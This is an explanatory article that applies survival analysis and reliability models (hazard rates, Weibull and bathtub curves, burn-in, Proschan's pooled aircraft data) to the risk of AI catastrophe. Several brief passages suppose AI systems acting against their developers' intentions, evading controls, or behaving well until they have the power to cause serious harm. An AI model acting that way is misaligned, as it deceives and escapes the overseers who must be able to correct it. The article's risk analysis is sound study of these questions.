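# Survival analysis and reliability models of AI catastrophe risk

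## What is a hazard rate, and what does it measure when the event is an AI catastrophe?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long an event takes to happen. Medical researchers use it to study the time until a patient dies or relapses. Engineers use the same mathematics, called reliability theory, to study the time until a machine part fails. The central quantity in both fields is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A small literature in philosophy, economics and AI safety applies these tools to a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, which nobody has observed.

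Suppose that every year carries a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. After a century it is 37 percent, and after a thousand years it is about 1 in 23,000. If the yearly risk is one in ten thousand instead, the chance of survival falls to roughly the same level after a hundred thousand years. With any fixed yearly risk, however small, the probability of surviving forever is zero.

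The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) give a version of this argument in *AI Survival Stories*, on a horizon of a few thousand years. They argue that most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch, and so leave a little risk. Over thousands of years these risks add up, so only near-perfect safety would be enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine" and put the chances of success close to zero. The arithmetic is sound, but whether it describes our situation depends on how we define "the risk each year".

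### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

The survival function S(t) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at t, given that none has happened before t. Over a very short interval dt, that chance is about h(t) × dt. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard rate added up from 0 to t.

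One line of reasoning connects the three. For the catastrophe to fall between t and t + dt, the world must first survive to t, which has probability S(t), and then fail in the interval, which has probability h(t) × dt. Survival therefore drops at the rate

dS/dt = −h(t) × S(t).

Dividing both sides by S(t) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln S(t), the natural logarithm of survival. That logarithm starts at zero, because S(0) = 1, and falls at the rate h(t). Adding up the falls from 0 to t gives ln S(t) = −H(t), or

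S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The probability of catastrophe by time t is 1 − exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard over a century is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63 percent. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the American standards agency's handbook for engineers, gives the same calculation for a component with a failure rate of 0.01 and a running time of 100 hours. The probability is below 100 percent because each year's hazard applies only to the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet, which shrinks over time.

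| Years at 1 percent a year | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 139 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 300 | 3.00 | 95% |

A probability of catastrophe can also be converted back into a cumulative hazard, H. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probability of survival is then 25 percent, so exp(−H) = 1/4 and H = ln 4, about 1.39. H is convenient because, unlike probabilities, the hazards from independent dangers can be added. Two independent dangers of 50 percent each have a cumulative hazard of ln 2, so their combined hazard is ln 4, which corresponds to a 75 percent risk. Similarly, a safety measure that halves the hazard behind a 75 percent risk lowers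 the risk to 50 percent, not 37.5 percent.

A hazard rate is a rate per unit of time, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. In Gan's scenario, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the end of a rapid run of AI progress. If it stayed there, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. The hazard in a future year also differs from the chance, as seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in that year, because the world has to last that long first. At a constant 1 percent a year, the hazard in the hundredth year is still 1 percent, but the chance today that the catastrophe happens in that year is only about 0.37 percent.

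A constant hazard is memoryless, so the chance of surviving the next t years doesn't depend on how long the world has already survived. If a world has survived s years at a constant hazard of λ a year, its chance of surviving t more is S(s + t) / S(s), which is exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs). The s cancels and leaves exp(−λt), the same chance a new world would have. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of a radioactive particle, whose remaining time before decay is independent of the time already elapsed. The expected wait for the event is always 1/λ, so at 1 percent a year it is 100 years, even after 90 safe ones. If we knew that the hazard of AI catastrophe was a constant 1 percent a year, a long safe record would not be evidence of lower future risk.

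The formula also shows that the opening argument could fail, because the probability of surviving forever is zero only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). For example, a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every fifty years adds up to about 0.72 over all time, which leaves a 49 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens.

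### Which event, and which clock

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "hazard" in the risk-management sense of a potential source of harm. In survival analysis, a hazard is a rate, which is meaningful only if we specify the event and what its rate is measured against.

"AI catastrophe" can refer to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited Elon Musk's risk figure of up to 20 percent alongside a 25 percent chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly", and called "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. The two figures may not refer to the same event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order,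 and calls it existential only if it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Every existential catastrophe also meets the broader definition, so the cumulative hazard of catastrophe is at least as large as that of existential catastrophe.

Even authors who write only about the worst outcomes define catastrophe differently. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic reduction of the population over thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but let people live much as they like. Gan would count that case as a catastrophe if it were permanent, because the event in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

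The event also needs a date and must be final. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes possible futures by biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency, and points out that a description of the world's state cannot by itself establish that a loss is irreversible. If people lose their influence gradually, there may be no day on which the catastrophe happens, and they could pass the point of no return without noticing. Modellers deal with this by stipulation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) defines the catastrophe as an "absorbing" loss of human control, a condition the world can enter but never leave. This makes S(t) well defined but does not make the event easier to recognise.

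A probability of catastrophe needs a time horizon, and a hazard rate needs a unit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observes that the probability of human extinction is one in the limit, since the universe will end, and that people who quote a probability of doom usually mean something like the next hundred years. Calendar time is the usual unit for a hazard rate, but often a poor one. Suppose that each deployment of a powerful AI system carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A thousand deployments a year then make a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If companies double the number of deployments every year, the yearly hazard doubles too, although no single deployment has become more dangerous. Calendar time also includes years in which nobody runs a dangerous system, even though those years add nothing to the exposure, which is the time, deployments or capability gained while the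 danger was present.

A hazard rate can also be measured per unit of capability instead of per unit of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner convert between the two by multiplying the hazard per year by the years that the world spends on each unit of technology. The total hazard is the same either way, but the shape of the curve can differ greatly. Gan measures capability on an index from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Over that range, at full speed, the hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold. The hazard per month rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, because progress speeds up and the world crosses the second half of the index in only three of the eighteen months.

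### State hazard and step hazard

The choice of clock matters because some dangers build up with time and others with progress. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state hazard comes from being in a certain condition, and it adds up while the condition lasts. Asteroids are the standard example. Unless somebody can deflect them, the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A step hazard comes from moving to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. An example is training an AI system stronger than any before it, with unknown properties.

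*Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a note from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats a step as an impulse of hazard, which multiplies the survival function S by a fixed factor at one moment. A step with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe multiplies S by 0.9 and adds about 0.105 to the cumulative hazard H, whether it comes in 2030 or 2060.

The EA Forum describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. Gan's model includes both step and state risks, which seems closer to how companies use AI. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs, so part of the danger is a state hazard. The hazard in any month is the state hazard at the current level of capability, plus the step hazard per unit of capability times the capability gained that month. If ten advances each add 0.05 to the cumulative hazard and each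 year adds another 0.02, spreading the advances over ten years gives a total of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Spreading them over twenty years gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, or 59 percent. Going slower raises the risk here only because the example leaves out any safety research that people might do in the extra ten years.

This distinction matters for the opening argument for eventual doom, which needs either a state hazard that never goes away or a series of risky steps that never ends. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery, which carries a large danger during the operation but avoids the small daily danger of leaving the disease untreated. He grants that there may be no single moment of launch. But if AI risk were like one operation followed by recovery, it would not keep accumulating,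 and the argument would fail. Cappelen and colleagues expect something like an endless series of steps. They argue that as long as AI systems remain safe, researchers will go on making them more powerful, and each gain in power can create dangers that the old safety techniques do not cover.

### A chance in one world, or an average over many

So far h(t) has stood for a physical chance, like the chance that an atom decays in the next second. Most quoted figures for AI are instead what Ord calls effective hazards, which also depend on what the observer knows. In Ord's example, an atom of an unknown isotope has one constant physical hazard. An observer who does not know the isotope has to spread belief over many possible hazards, and the effective hazard is the average of these, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is.

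The same applies to AI. Nobody knows whether alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) is easy or hard. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the hazard is 0.2 percent a year if alignment is easy and 1.8 percent if it is hard. The average hazard today is 1 percent, but the actual hazard is not 1 percent in either case, and treating the average as a constant gives the wrong answer. The chance of surviving a century is half of exp(−0.2) plus half of exp(−1.8), which is 49 percent, so the risk is 51 percent rather than the 63 percent in the table above.

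The difference arises because the opening argument treats every year as an independent draw. This is right for a single world with a known, constant hazard. But when we are uncertain which world we are in, the risks in different years are correlated, because if alignment is easy, it is easy in both 2030 and 2080. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by saying that small risks tend to accumulate *if* they are not perfectly correlated. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, Bates makes a related objection to single figures, that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates concludes that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is below 3 percent, though the objection to averages does not depend on that estimate.

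An engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate by running a few hundred pumps and counting the failures. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. The event is terminal, so it can happen at most once, and we have only one history to observe. In survival analysis terms, the data set has a single subject, and that subject is censored, meaning we know only that its lifetime is longer than the time elapsed so far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of AI existential risk rely instead on theoretical arguments, expert judgment and reasoning about scenarios that have never occurred. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* tried out a mortality table for humanity and concluded that we do not know enough to make a sensible one. Gan also says that the numbers in the scenario are not estimates and only show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply.

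The formulas can still reveal inconsistencies between judgments. If someone puts the hazard at 1 percent a year today and the total risk over the coming century at 20 percent, the second figure implies a cumulative hazard of about 0.22, while a constant 1 percent rate would give 1. That person must expect the hazard to fall, be averaging over possible worlds with different hazards, or have made a mistake.

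## What shapes can a hazard take over time, and what would produce each in AI?

Whether to expect the hazard to fall depends on what would lower it and how quickly. Reliability engineers have long studied falling, constant and rising hazards in manufactured products, and one formula can describe all three.

### The Weibull model

In the Weibull model, the cumulative hazard is

H(t) = (t/s)^k,

and the hazard rate, which is the rate of change of H, is

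h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1).

The scale s is the time at which the cumulative hazard reaches 1, so the probability of failure by then is 63 percent whatever the value of k. The hazard falls over time if the shape k is below 1, stays constant at 1/s if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* gives the example of fuel pumps with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. A pump that runs 800 hours a year has run 4,000 hours after five years, so its cumulative hazard is 0.5^1.5, or 0.35, and about 30 percent of such pumps fail by then.

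Suppose the cumulative hazard of an AI catastrophe is 0.02 in the first year, a risk of about 2 percent. Then H(t) = 0.02 × t^k, with t in years.

| Shape k | Hazard at year 1 | Hazard at year 50 | Risk by year 10 | Risk by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% a year | 0.14% a year | 6% | 13% |
| 1 | 2% a year | 2% a year | 18% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 3% a year | 21% a year | 47% | 99.9% |

The first-year risk is the same in all three rows, so one safe year gives no reason to prefer one shape to another. By year 50, the risk ranges from 13 percent to near certainty.

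For every k above 0, though, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero even when the hazard is falling. At k = 0.5, the hazard halves each time the elapsed time quadruples, so a hazard of 1 percent in year 1 falls to 0.5 percent in year 4 and 0.25 percent in year 16. The cumulative risk still reaches 63 percent after 2,500 years and 95 percent after 22,500. A hazard that halves every fifty years adds up to a finite total, which leaves some chance of surviving forever.

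The weakest-link argument is one theoretical reason to expect a Weibull curve. Suppose a system has n similar, independent ways to fail and breaks down as soon as one occurs. If the chance that a particular one has occurred by time t is about c × t^k while t is small, the cumulative hazards add up to about n × c × t^k, which is a Weibull curve. NIST suggests this may explain why the model works well for capacitors, ball bearings and relays. There may also be many paths to an AI catastrophe, but nobody has shown that they are similar or independent.

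Engineers often choose a Weibull curve for convenience, even for electronic parts. Lawrence (1964), in *An Investigation of the Burn-in and Related Problems*, complained that those who assumed one for semiconductors usually had little statistical support for it. Lawrence worked from the weaker assumption that the failure rate never rises. The case for any exact curve is weaker still for AI catastrophe, where there is a single history and no failures. The table is best read as a comparison of three directions the hazard could take, not as a forecast.

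### The bathtub curve and its critics

A Weibull hazard can move in only one direction, but many engineers expect a product's failure rate to fall, level off and eventually rise, a pattern they call the bathtub curve. As NIST describes it, the failure rate is high at first but drops quickly, usually over several weeks to a few months, as early defects surface. It then stays roughly constant for most of the product's useful life, when failures are random. Finally, it climbs as materials wear out.

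The idea came from nineteenth-century life and maritime insurers, who used failure rates to set prices. The first bathtub plots were actuarial, which is why engineers still call the early phase "infant mortality". Glaser (1978), in *Bathtub and Related Failure Rate Characterizations*, attributes human deaths in infancy to hereditary defects, most deaths in the middle of life to accidents, and deaths in old age to accumulated damage.

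Because independent hazards add, three Weibull hazards can combine into a bathtub-shaped one, which falls at first and rises later. Suppose the cumulative hazards after t years are 0.02 × t^0.5 for early defects, 0.002 × t for accidents and (t/100)^4 for wear-out. The total hazard is 1.2 percent a year in year 1 and 0.46 percent in year 25, then rises to 0.84 percent in year 50 and 4.3 percent in year 100. Someone with only the first twenty years of data would see a falling hazard and no sign of the later rise.

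NIST says that most products follow the bathtub curve. But in three studies cited in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, including one by United Airlines and one by the US Navy, the full bathtub fitted only 3 to 4 percent of the equipment sampled. In general, about 90 percent of the equipment had no identifiable wear-out period. In the Navy's study, though, 20 percent of the equipment did wear out, perhaps partly because of corrosion at sea, and most of the equipment had no infant mortality, because the Navy tests and runs in equipment before putting it into service.

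According to the article, readers should look at each study before accepting these results. Part of the disagreement may arise because owners replace equipment before it is old enough to wear out. Engineers also rarely have enough short-term and long-term failure data to fit a bathtub curve to a product, according to *Reliability terminology*, a guide from the chip maker Texas Instruments.

Another criticism, from Klutke, Kiessler and Wortman's *A critical look at the bathtub curve* (2003), is that a hazard is unlikely in practice to be falling near time zero. A Weibull hazard with k below 1 is infinite at time zero, which is hard to believe of a real product. A defect may also take a while to cause a failure, in which case the hazard would rise briefly before it fell. Lawrence mentions semiconductor data with such an early rise, though most of the tests Lawrence reviewed showed only a fall.

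A new AI model might follow the same pattern. At release, few people have connected it to important systems and few attackers have learned how to misuse it. As both numbers grow, the monthly hazard could rise for some time before any fixes lower it. If this conjecture is right, a few weeks without incident after a release are weak evidence that the early danger has passed.

### Early faults and burn-in

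Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer (1966), in *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-in" Process*, give a simple explanation for infant mortality. A small percentage of items are defective and tend to fail soon after they go into use, which leaves mostly good items. The average hazard can therefore fall without any single item getting safer. They cite data in which the failure rate of integrated circuits roughly follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.5.

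Manufacturers take advantage of this through burn-in, running every item for a while before shipping so that the weak ones fail in the factory. Lawrence links the need for such reliable parts to missiles and satellites, where nobody can replace a failed part.

Burn-in helps only if the hazard is falling. Suppose a part has a cumulative hazard of 0.02 × t^k, with t in years, and its maker runs it for a year before selling it. At k = 0.5, this lowers the cumulative hazard in the customer's first year from 0.02 to 0.008. At k = 1 it makes no difference, and at k = 1.5 it raises the cumulative hazard to 0.037, because the test uses up the year when the part is least likely to fail. Klutke and colleagues urge great care in using hazard curves to plan burn-in.

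In AI, the closest equivalent is to test a model before release and then release it in stages. The hazard of catastrophe would fall over time only if developers discovered dangerous faults through survivable failures and fixed them faster than new ones appeared. Ordinary software provides some support for this. *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a guide from the statistics software maker Minitab, cites program errors as an example of a falling hazard because they are more likely near the release of a new program.

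However, software does not improve with age alone. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes software reliability problems as deterministic, meaning that the same input under the same conditions triggers the same fault. Failures become rarer if programmers fix the fault or users stop triggering it. If the code and the way people used it stayed the same, the failure rate would remain constant.

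Some data on language models exist, but they concern everyday faults. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses problems reported by users of open-source models. Users reported 68 percent fewer problems with Llama 3 than with Llama 2. In another family of models, Qwen, the total hardly changed, with 245 reports for the original and 247 for Qwen2.5. But the share of reports about incorrect behaviour rose from 21 percent for the original Qwen, where crashes made up 60 percent, to 40 percent for Qwen2.5.

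These numbers compare one generation with the next, so they do not measure how the failure rate of a single model changes with age. They also depend on how many people use each model and report problems. The shift from crashes to incorrect behaviour is only partly reassuring, because a wrong answer is easier to miss than a crash.

Bug reports also measure something different from the hazard of a catastrophe. NIST uses "hazard rate" only for the first failure of things that nobody repairs, and "repair rate" for how often a repairable system breaks down. Developers can repair a language model after finding a bug, but nobody could use a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover to find and fix its cause. Fixing ordinary bugs might also remove the causes of catastrophe, but this is a conjecture. It may hold for some dangers, such as an agent that deletes files it should not touch, and fail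 for others, such as a model that behaves well until it has the power to do serious harm.

Testing may also miss faults that appear only in real use. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites experiments in which AI agents that had performed well under controlled conditions did tasks in the wrong order, used tools incorrectly and failed silently. An AI model is harder to burn in than a chip, which a manufacturer can run much as a customer would. A laboratory can't recreate everything that millions of people will do with a model, and it wouldn't want to create the conditions for a real catastrophe to see whether one happens.

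### A steady rate of accidents

A hazard is constant when failures come from random shocks and the system stays equally vulnerable to them as it ages. NIST gives the example of cosmic ray particles, which arrive at a constant average rate. A long series of steps, each of which risks failure, can also produce a constant hazard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests this as a reason AI agents might fail at a constant rate during a task, since longer tasks have more of these steps.

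The hazard of AI catastrophe would be constant if the number of dangerous opportunities each year and the chance that each one leads to disaster both stayed the same, or if changes in the two cancelled out. For example, if companies deploy twice as many AI systems and each becomes half as dangerous, the total hazard does not change. But there is no reason to expect these changes to keep cancelling out for long. A constant hazard is a convenient starting point, but its use for AI catastrophe is a conjecture.

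### Why the hazard might rise

Software doesn't physically wear out, and the chips it runs on may show little sign of age. Lawrence describes tests of 10,300 semiconductor devices that found no wear-out. James Albright, a retired Air Force pilot, writes in Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* that computerised design and maintenance have almost eliminated the wear-out phase in modern aircraft. A rising hazard in AI would therefore have to come from changes in what AI systems can do or in the world around them.

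Growing capability is the most obvious reason the hazard from AI might rise over time. A more capable system can do more damage if it acts against its developers' intentions, and it may be better at avoiding their controls. In Gan's illustrative scenario, for example, the monthly hazard climbs steeply as AI progress speeds up.

The hazard could also rise while a model stays the same. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on it, a fault that was once a nuisance could become a disaster, and switching the model off would be more disruptive. Attackers may also learn to bypass its safeguards and share their methods. These mechanisms are plausible, but we can only conjecture that any of them will raise the hazard of catastrophe, because developers may strengthen their defences at the same time.

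A hazard can also rise because safeguards fail without anyone noticing. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if two independent safeguards have both failed, that each fails at a constant rate of 10 percent a year, and that nobody checks them. After one year without a catastrophe, there is a 17 percent chance that one safeguard has already failed. The other would then fail at 10 percent a year, so the hazard is 17 percent of 10 percent, or 1.7 percent a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that one has failed is 77 percent, and the hazard is 7.7 percent a year. It keeps rising towards 10 percent even though neither safeguard has become more likely to fail. Regular inspections and repairs would prevent most of this rise.

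Upkeep matters for hardware too. Albright recalls that the C-141, a military transport plane, became less ready for missions in each of three years when the Air Force cut its maintenance budget. Something similar could happen in AI if the number of systems grew much faster than the number of people who oversee them, though this too is a conjecture.

### New releases restart the clock

The examples so far follow a single system as it ages, but AI companies often replace their models, and every new model can bring new faults. Albright describes the same problem in aircraft software, where manufacturers release changes in groups and each release starts a new cycle of reliability problems. The failure rate looks like a "worn sawtooth" instead of a bathtub, and its peaks get lower over time if all goes well. Electronic Design's *Stabilize Software Upgrades in Critical Systems* also describes a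 spike in failures after each release, and adds that fixing old bugs can introduce new ones.

The Weibull model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a company releases N models at equal intervals over a period T, and that each one replaces the last and restarts the clock at zero. Each model is in service for T/N, so it contributes (T/(Ns))^k to the cumulative hazard. The total for all N models is

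N × (T/(Ns))^k = N^(1−k) × (T/s)^k.

The cumulative hazard is N^(1−k) times what it would be with a single model used for the whole period. At k = 0.5, releasing models four times as often doubles it (4^0.5 = 2). The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which k is 0.5 and a model's first year adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard.

| Release schedule | Cumulative hazard over 50 years | Probability of catastrophe |
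|---|---|---|
| One model for 50 years | 0.14 | 13% |
| A new model every year | 1.00 | 63% |
| A new model every three months | 2.00 | 86% |
| A new model every month | 3.46 | 97% |

If a new model comes out every year, the risk over fifty years is the same as under a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, even though each model's hazard falls throughout its life. Releasing models more often raises the average hazard. A developer could therefore show that each of its models becomes safer after release, even as the total danger grows.

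The effect of restarting the clock depends on k. At k = 1, it changes nothing. At k = 1.5, releasing four times as often halves the cumulative hazard, because each model is retired before its hazard has risen far. Overhauling machines on a fixed schedule works the same way, and helps only if they wear out. Reliabilityweb reports that the Navy's analysts found no relationship between overhaul time and reliability for most submarine components.

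The idea that the hazard restarts completely with each new model is a conjecture, and probably too simple. A new model can inherit safeguards from the old one, and its developers may have learned from earlier mistakes. It can also be more capable and so more dangerous. Suppose that a company releases a model every year and the first adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard. If every later model adds the same amount, the risk of a catastrophe over twenty years is 33 percent. If each adds 10 percent less than the one before, the risk is 16 percent, and if each adds 10 percent more, it is 68 percent. The trend in hazard from one model to the next can therefore matter as much as the trend within each model's lifetime.

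The fall in reports from Llama 2 to Llama 3 hints that the peaks may be shrinking for everyday faults. Electronic Design describes how one company flattened its failure curve by limiting the new functions in each release. Developers of the most advanced AI would find this difficult, since new abilities are usually the main reason for releasing a new model.

Old models may also stay in use. Suppose companies release one model a year and never withdraw any, and people keep using them all as much as before. With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard after fifty years is 0.02 × (√1 + √2 + … + √50), or about 4.8, which means a risk of more than 99 percent. This total grows roughly as t^1.5, so the overall hazard rises like a Weibull hazard with k = 1.5 even though each model's hazard falls. In practice, most users would move to newer models, which would reduce the exposure from old ones, but developers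 can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Customers can protect themselves from failures in ordinary software by waiting. Electronic Design notes that the spike after each release encourages them to delay upgrading until others have run into the first failures. Waiting would not protect them from a global AI catastrophe, which would affect them even if they had not upgraded. Their delay would reduce the risk only if it meant fewer people used the new model while it was most dangerous, or if early users' failures were mild enough for developers to learn from them.

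## How can the average hazard fall when no world's hazard falls?

The standard example is Frank Proschan's 1963 paper *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, which studies the times between air conditioning failures on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When Proschan pooled the data from all the aircraft, the hazard seemed to fall the longer a unit had run since its last repair. But the hazard for each aircraft was constant. The pooled hazard fell because the aircraft had different failure rates.

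Units with a high failure rate rarely run for long without failing, so most of the units that have run for 200 hours without a failure belong to the more reliable aircraft. The failure rate in this group is therefore lower, although no unit in it has improved.

### The aircraft data

Statisticians have often reused Proschan's data, which contain 213 intervals. The table covers four of the aircraft, with averages calculated from the published intervals.

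| Aircraft | Number of intervals | Average hours between failures | Failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7912 | 30 | 59.6 | 16.8 |
| Number 3 | 29 | 83.5 | 12.0 |
| 7907 | 6 | 82.2 | 12.2 |
| 7916 | 6 | 106.5 | 9.4 |

A constant hazard produces exponentially distributed intervals, and statistical tests did not reject that distribution for any of these aircraft. *On Weighted Generalized Entropy for Double Truncated Distribution* (2020) tested aircraft 7912, and *A goodness-of-fit test for testing exponentiality based on normalized dynamic survival extropy* (2024) tested aircraft 3. *Improved estimation of positive powers of scale parameters of exponential distributions* (2026) tested the other two against a version of the distribution that allows a short failure-free period at the start. Those two aircraft have only six intervals each, so the tests could miss a large departure from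 a constant hazard.

The fall in the pooled failure rate is hard to see by eye in these 71 intervals, and Proschan needed data from the whole fleet and a formal test to detect it. The rate here is 14.7 failures per 1,000 hours in the first 50 hours after a repair and 7.5 between 100 and 200 hours. Beyond 200 hours it rises to 20, but that figure is based on only eight failures.

*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes Proschan's analysis. Proschan first tested whether each aircraft's intervals tended to get longer or shorter over time, combined the results, and found no significant trend. A similar test supported a constant hazard for each aircraft. Proschan then pooled the intervals and tested whether they could all have come from a single constant rate. If they had, a result as extreme as the observed one would have occurred only about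 7 times in 1,000. Proschan concluded that "to each plane may correspond a different failure rate".

Lindqvist also reports a later analysis that mostly agrees. It gives each system a frailty, an unobserved multiplier on its hazard. The frailties average 1 and have a variance of about 0.11, so a typical system's failure rate is about a third above or below the average. But the analysis also found that failures become slightly more frequent with age, by about 12 percent each time a system's age doubles (p = 0.022). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, reanalysed the same data and found that the failures of aircraft 7912 came closer together over time while those of aircraft 7913 came further apart. The hazard of each aircraft was therefore only roughly constant. The overall trend was still towards more failures, so the data don't suggest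 that air conditioners improve with use.

### The mixture theorem

Proschan's explanation rests on a theorem that *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) credits to Barlow, Marshall and Proschan. The theorem says that if every unit in a mixture has a decreasing hazard, the mixture does too. A constant hazard counts as a borderline case of a decreasing one because it never rises. The theorem holds for any number of groups and any starting proportions. If the groups have different constant hazards, the mixture's hazard must fall.

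Units can differ in ways that aren't visible. *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a University of Surrey blog post by a physicist, applies Proschan's idea to small droplets in which crystals form. The droplets look the same, but a few may contain a speck of dirt that makes a crystal form sooner. The logarithm of the share of droplets still without a crystal falls in a straight line over time if they all have the same constant hazard, but gradually flattens if their hazards differ.

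Burn-in relies on the same effect, which medical statisticians have also long known about. Lindqvist notes that the frailest individuals tend to die first, which lowers the population's hazard, and that researchers have often misinterpreted the decline.

### Two possible worlds

We can replace the aircraft with possible worlds. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and we think the two are equally likely. The hazard of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent a year if alignment is hard and 0.1 percent a year if it is easy. Both hazards start in year 0 and never change. These numbers are only an illustration.

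At the start, the average hazard is halfway between the two, or 5.05 percent a year. To find it at year 10, given that no catastrophe has happened, we multiply each world's starting probability by its chance of surviving ten years:

- hard world: 0.5 × exp(−1) = 0.184
- easy world: 0.5 × exp(−0.01) = 0.495

The total, 0.679, is the overall chance of surviving that long. The hard world contributes 0.184 of it, or 27 percent, and the easy world contributes the other 73 percent. These shares are the new weights, so the average hazard is now 0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 0.1, or about 2.8 percent. The aggregate hazard is an average weighted in this way, by each world's chance of having survived so far.

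| Year | Chance of surviving this long if alignment is hard | Chance if it is easy | Weight of the hard world | Weight of the easy world | Aggregate hazard a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 37% | 99% | 27% | 73% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 98% | 12% | 88% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 97% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.58% |
| 40 | 1.8% | 96% | 1.9% | 98.1% | 0.29% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 95% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.17% |

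The aggregate hazard falls by a factor of about 30 in fifty years because the weights on the two worlds change, even though neither world becomes safer. The two hazards differ by 9.9 percentage points per year, so the odds of the hard world against the easy one halve every seven years (exp(−0.099 × 7) ≈ 0.5).

The weights, like the hazard rate itself, have to be conditional on survival. If they stayed at 50 percent, the average would stay at 5.05 percent forever, and the hard world would still have half the weight at year 50, when it would almost certainly have ended already.

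The aggregate hazard cannot fall below the hazard of the safest world. If the hazard in the easy world were 2 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the aggregate hazard would be 2.1 percent at year 50 and would never fall below 2 percent. The low figures in the table depend on assuming that a very safe world is a real possibility.

### The slope of the aggregate hazard

A general rule describes how fast the aggregate hazard A falls. If each world i has a hazard hᵢ and a weight wᵢ, then A is the sum of wᵢ × hᵢ over all worlds.

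The weight of a world is its starting probability times its chance of surviving, divided by the overall chance of surviving. The top of this fraction shrinks at the proportional rate hᵢ, and the bottom shrinks at the proportional rate A. The weight therefore changes at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ × (A − hᵢ).

A world with an above-average hazard loses weight, and a world with a below-average hazard gains it.

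Each term wᵢ × hᵢ can change because the world's own hazard changes or because its weight does. The changes in the hazards add up to the average slope across the worlds, using the current weights. The changes in the weights contribute the sum of wᵢ × (A − hᵢ) × hᵢ, which equals A² minus the average of hᵢ². That is the variance of the hazards with a minus sign in front. So

dA/dt = (average slope of the hazards) − (variance of the hazards).

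Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, derive the two-group version as a step in a proof. They compare the effect of pooling to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

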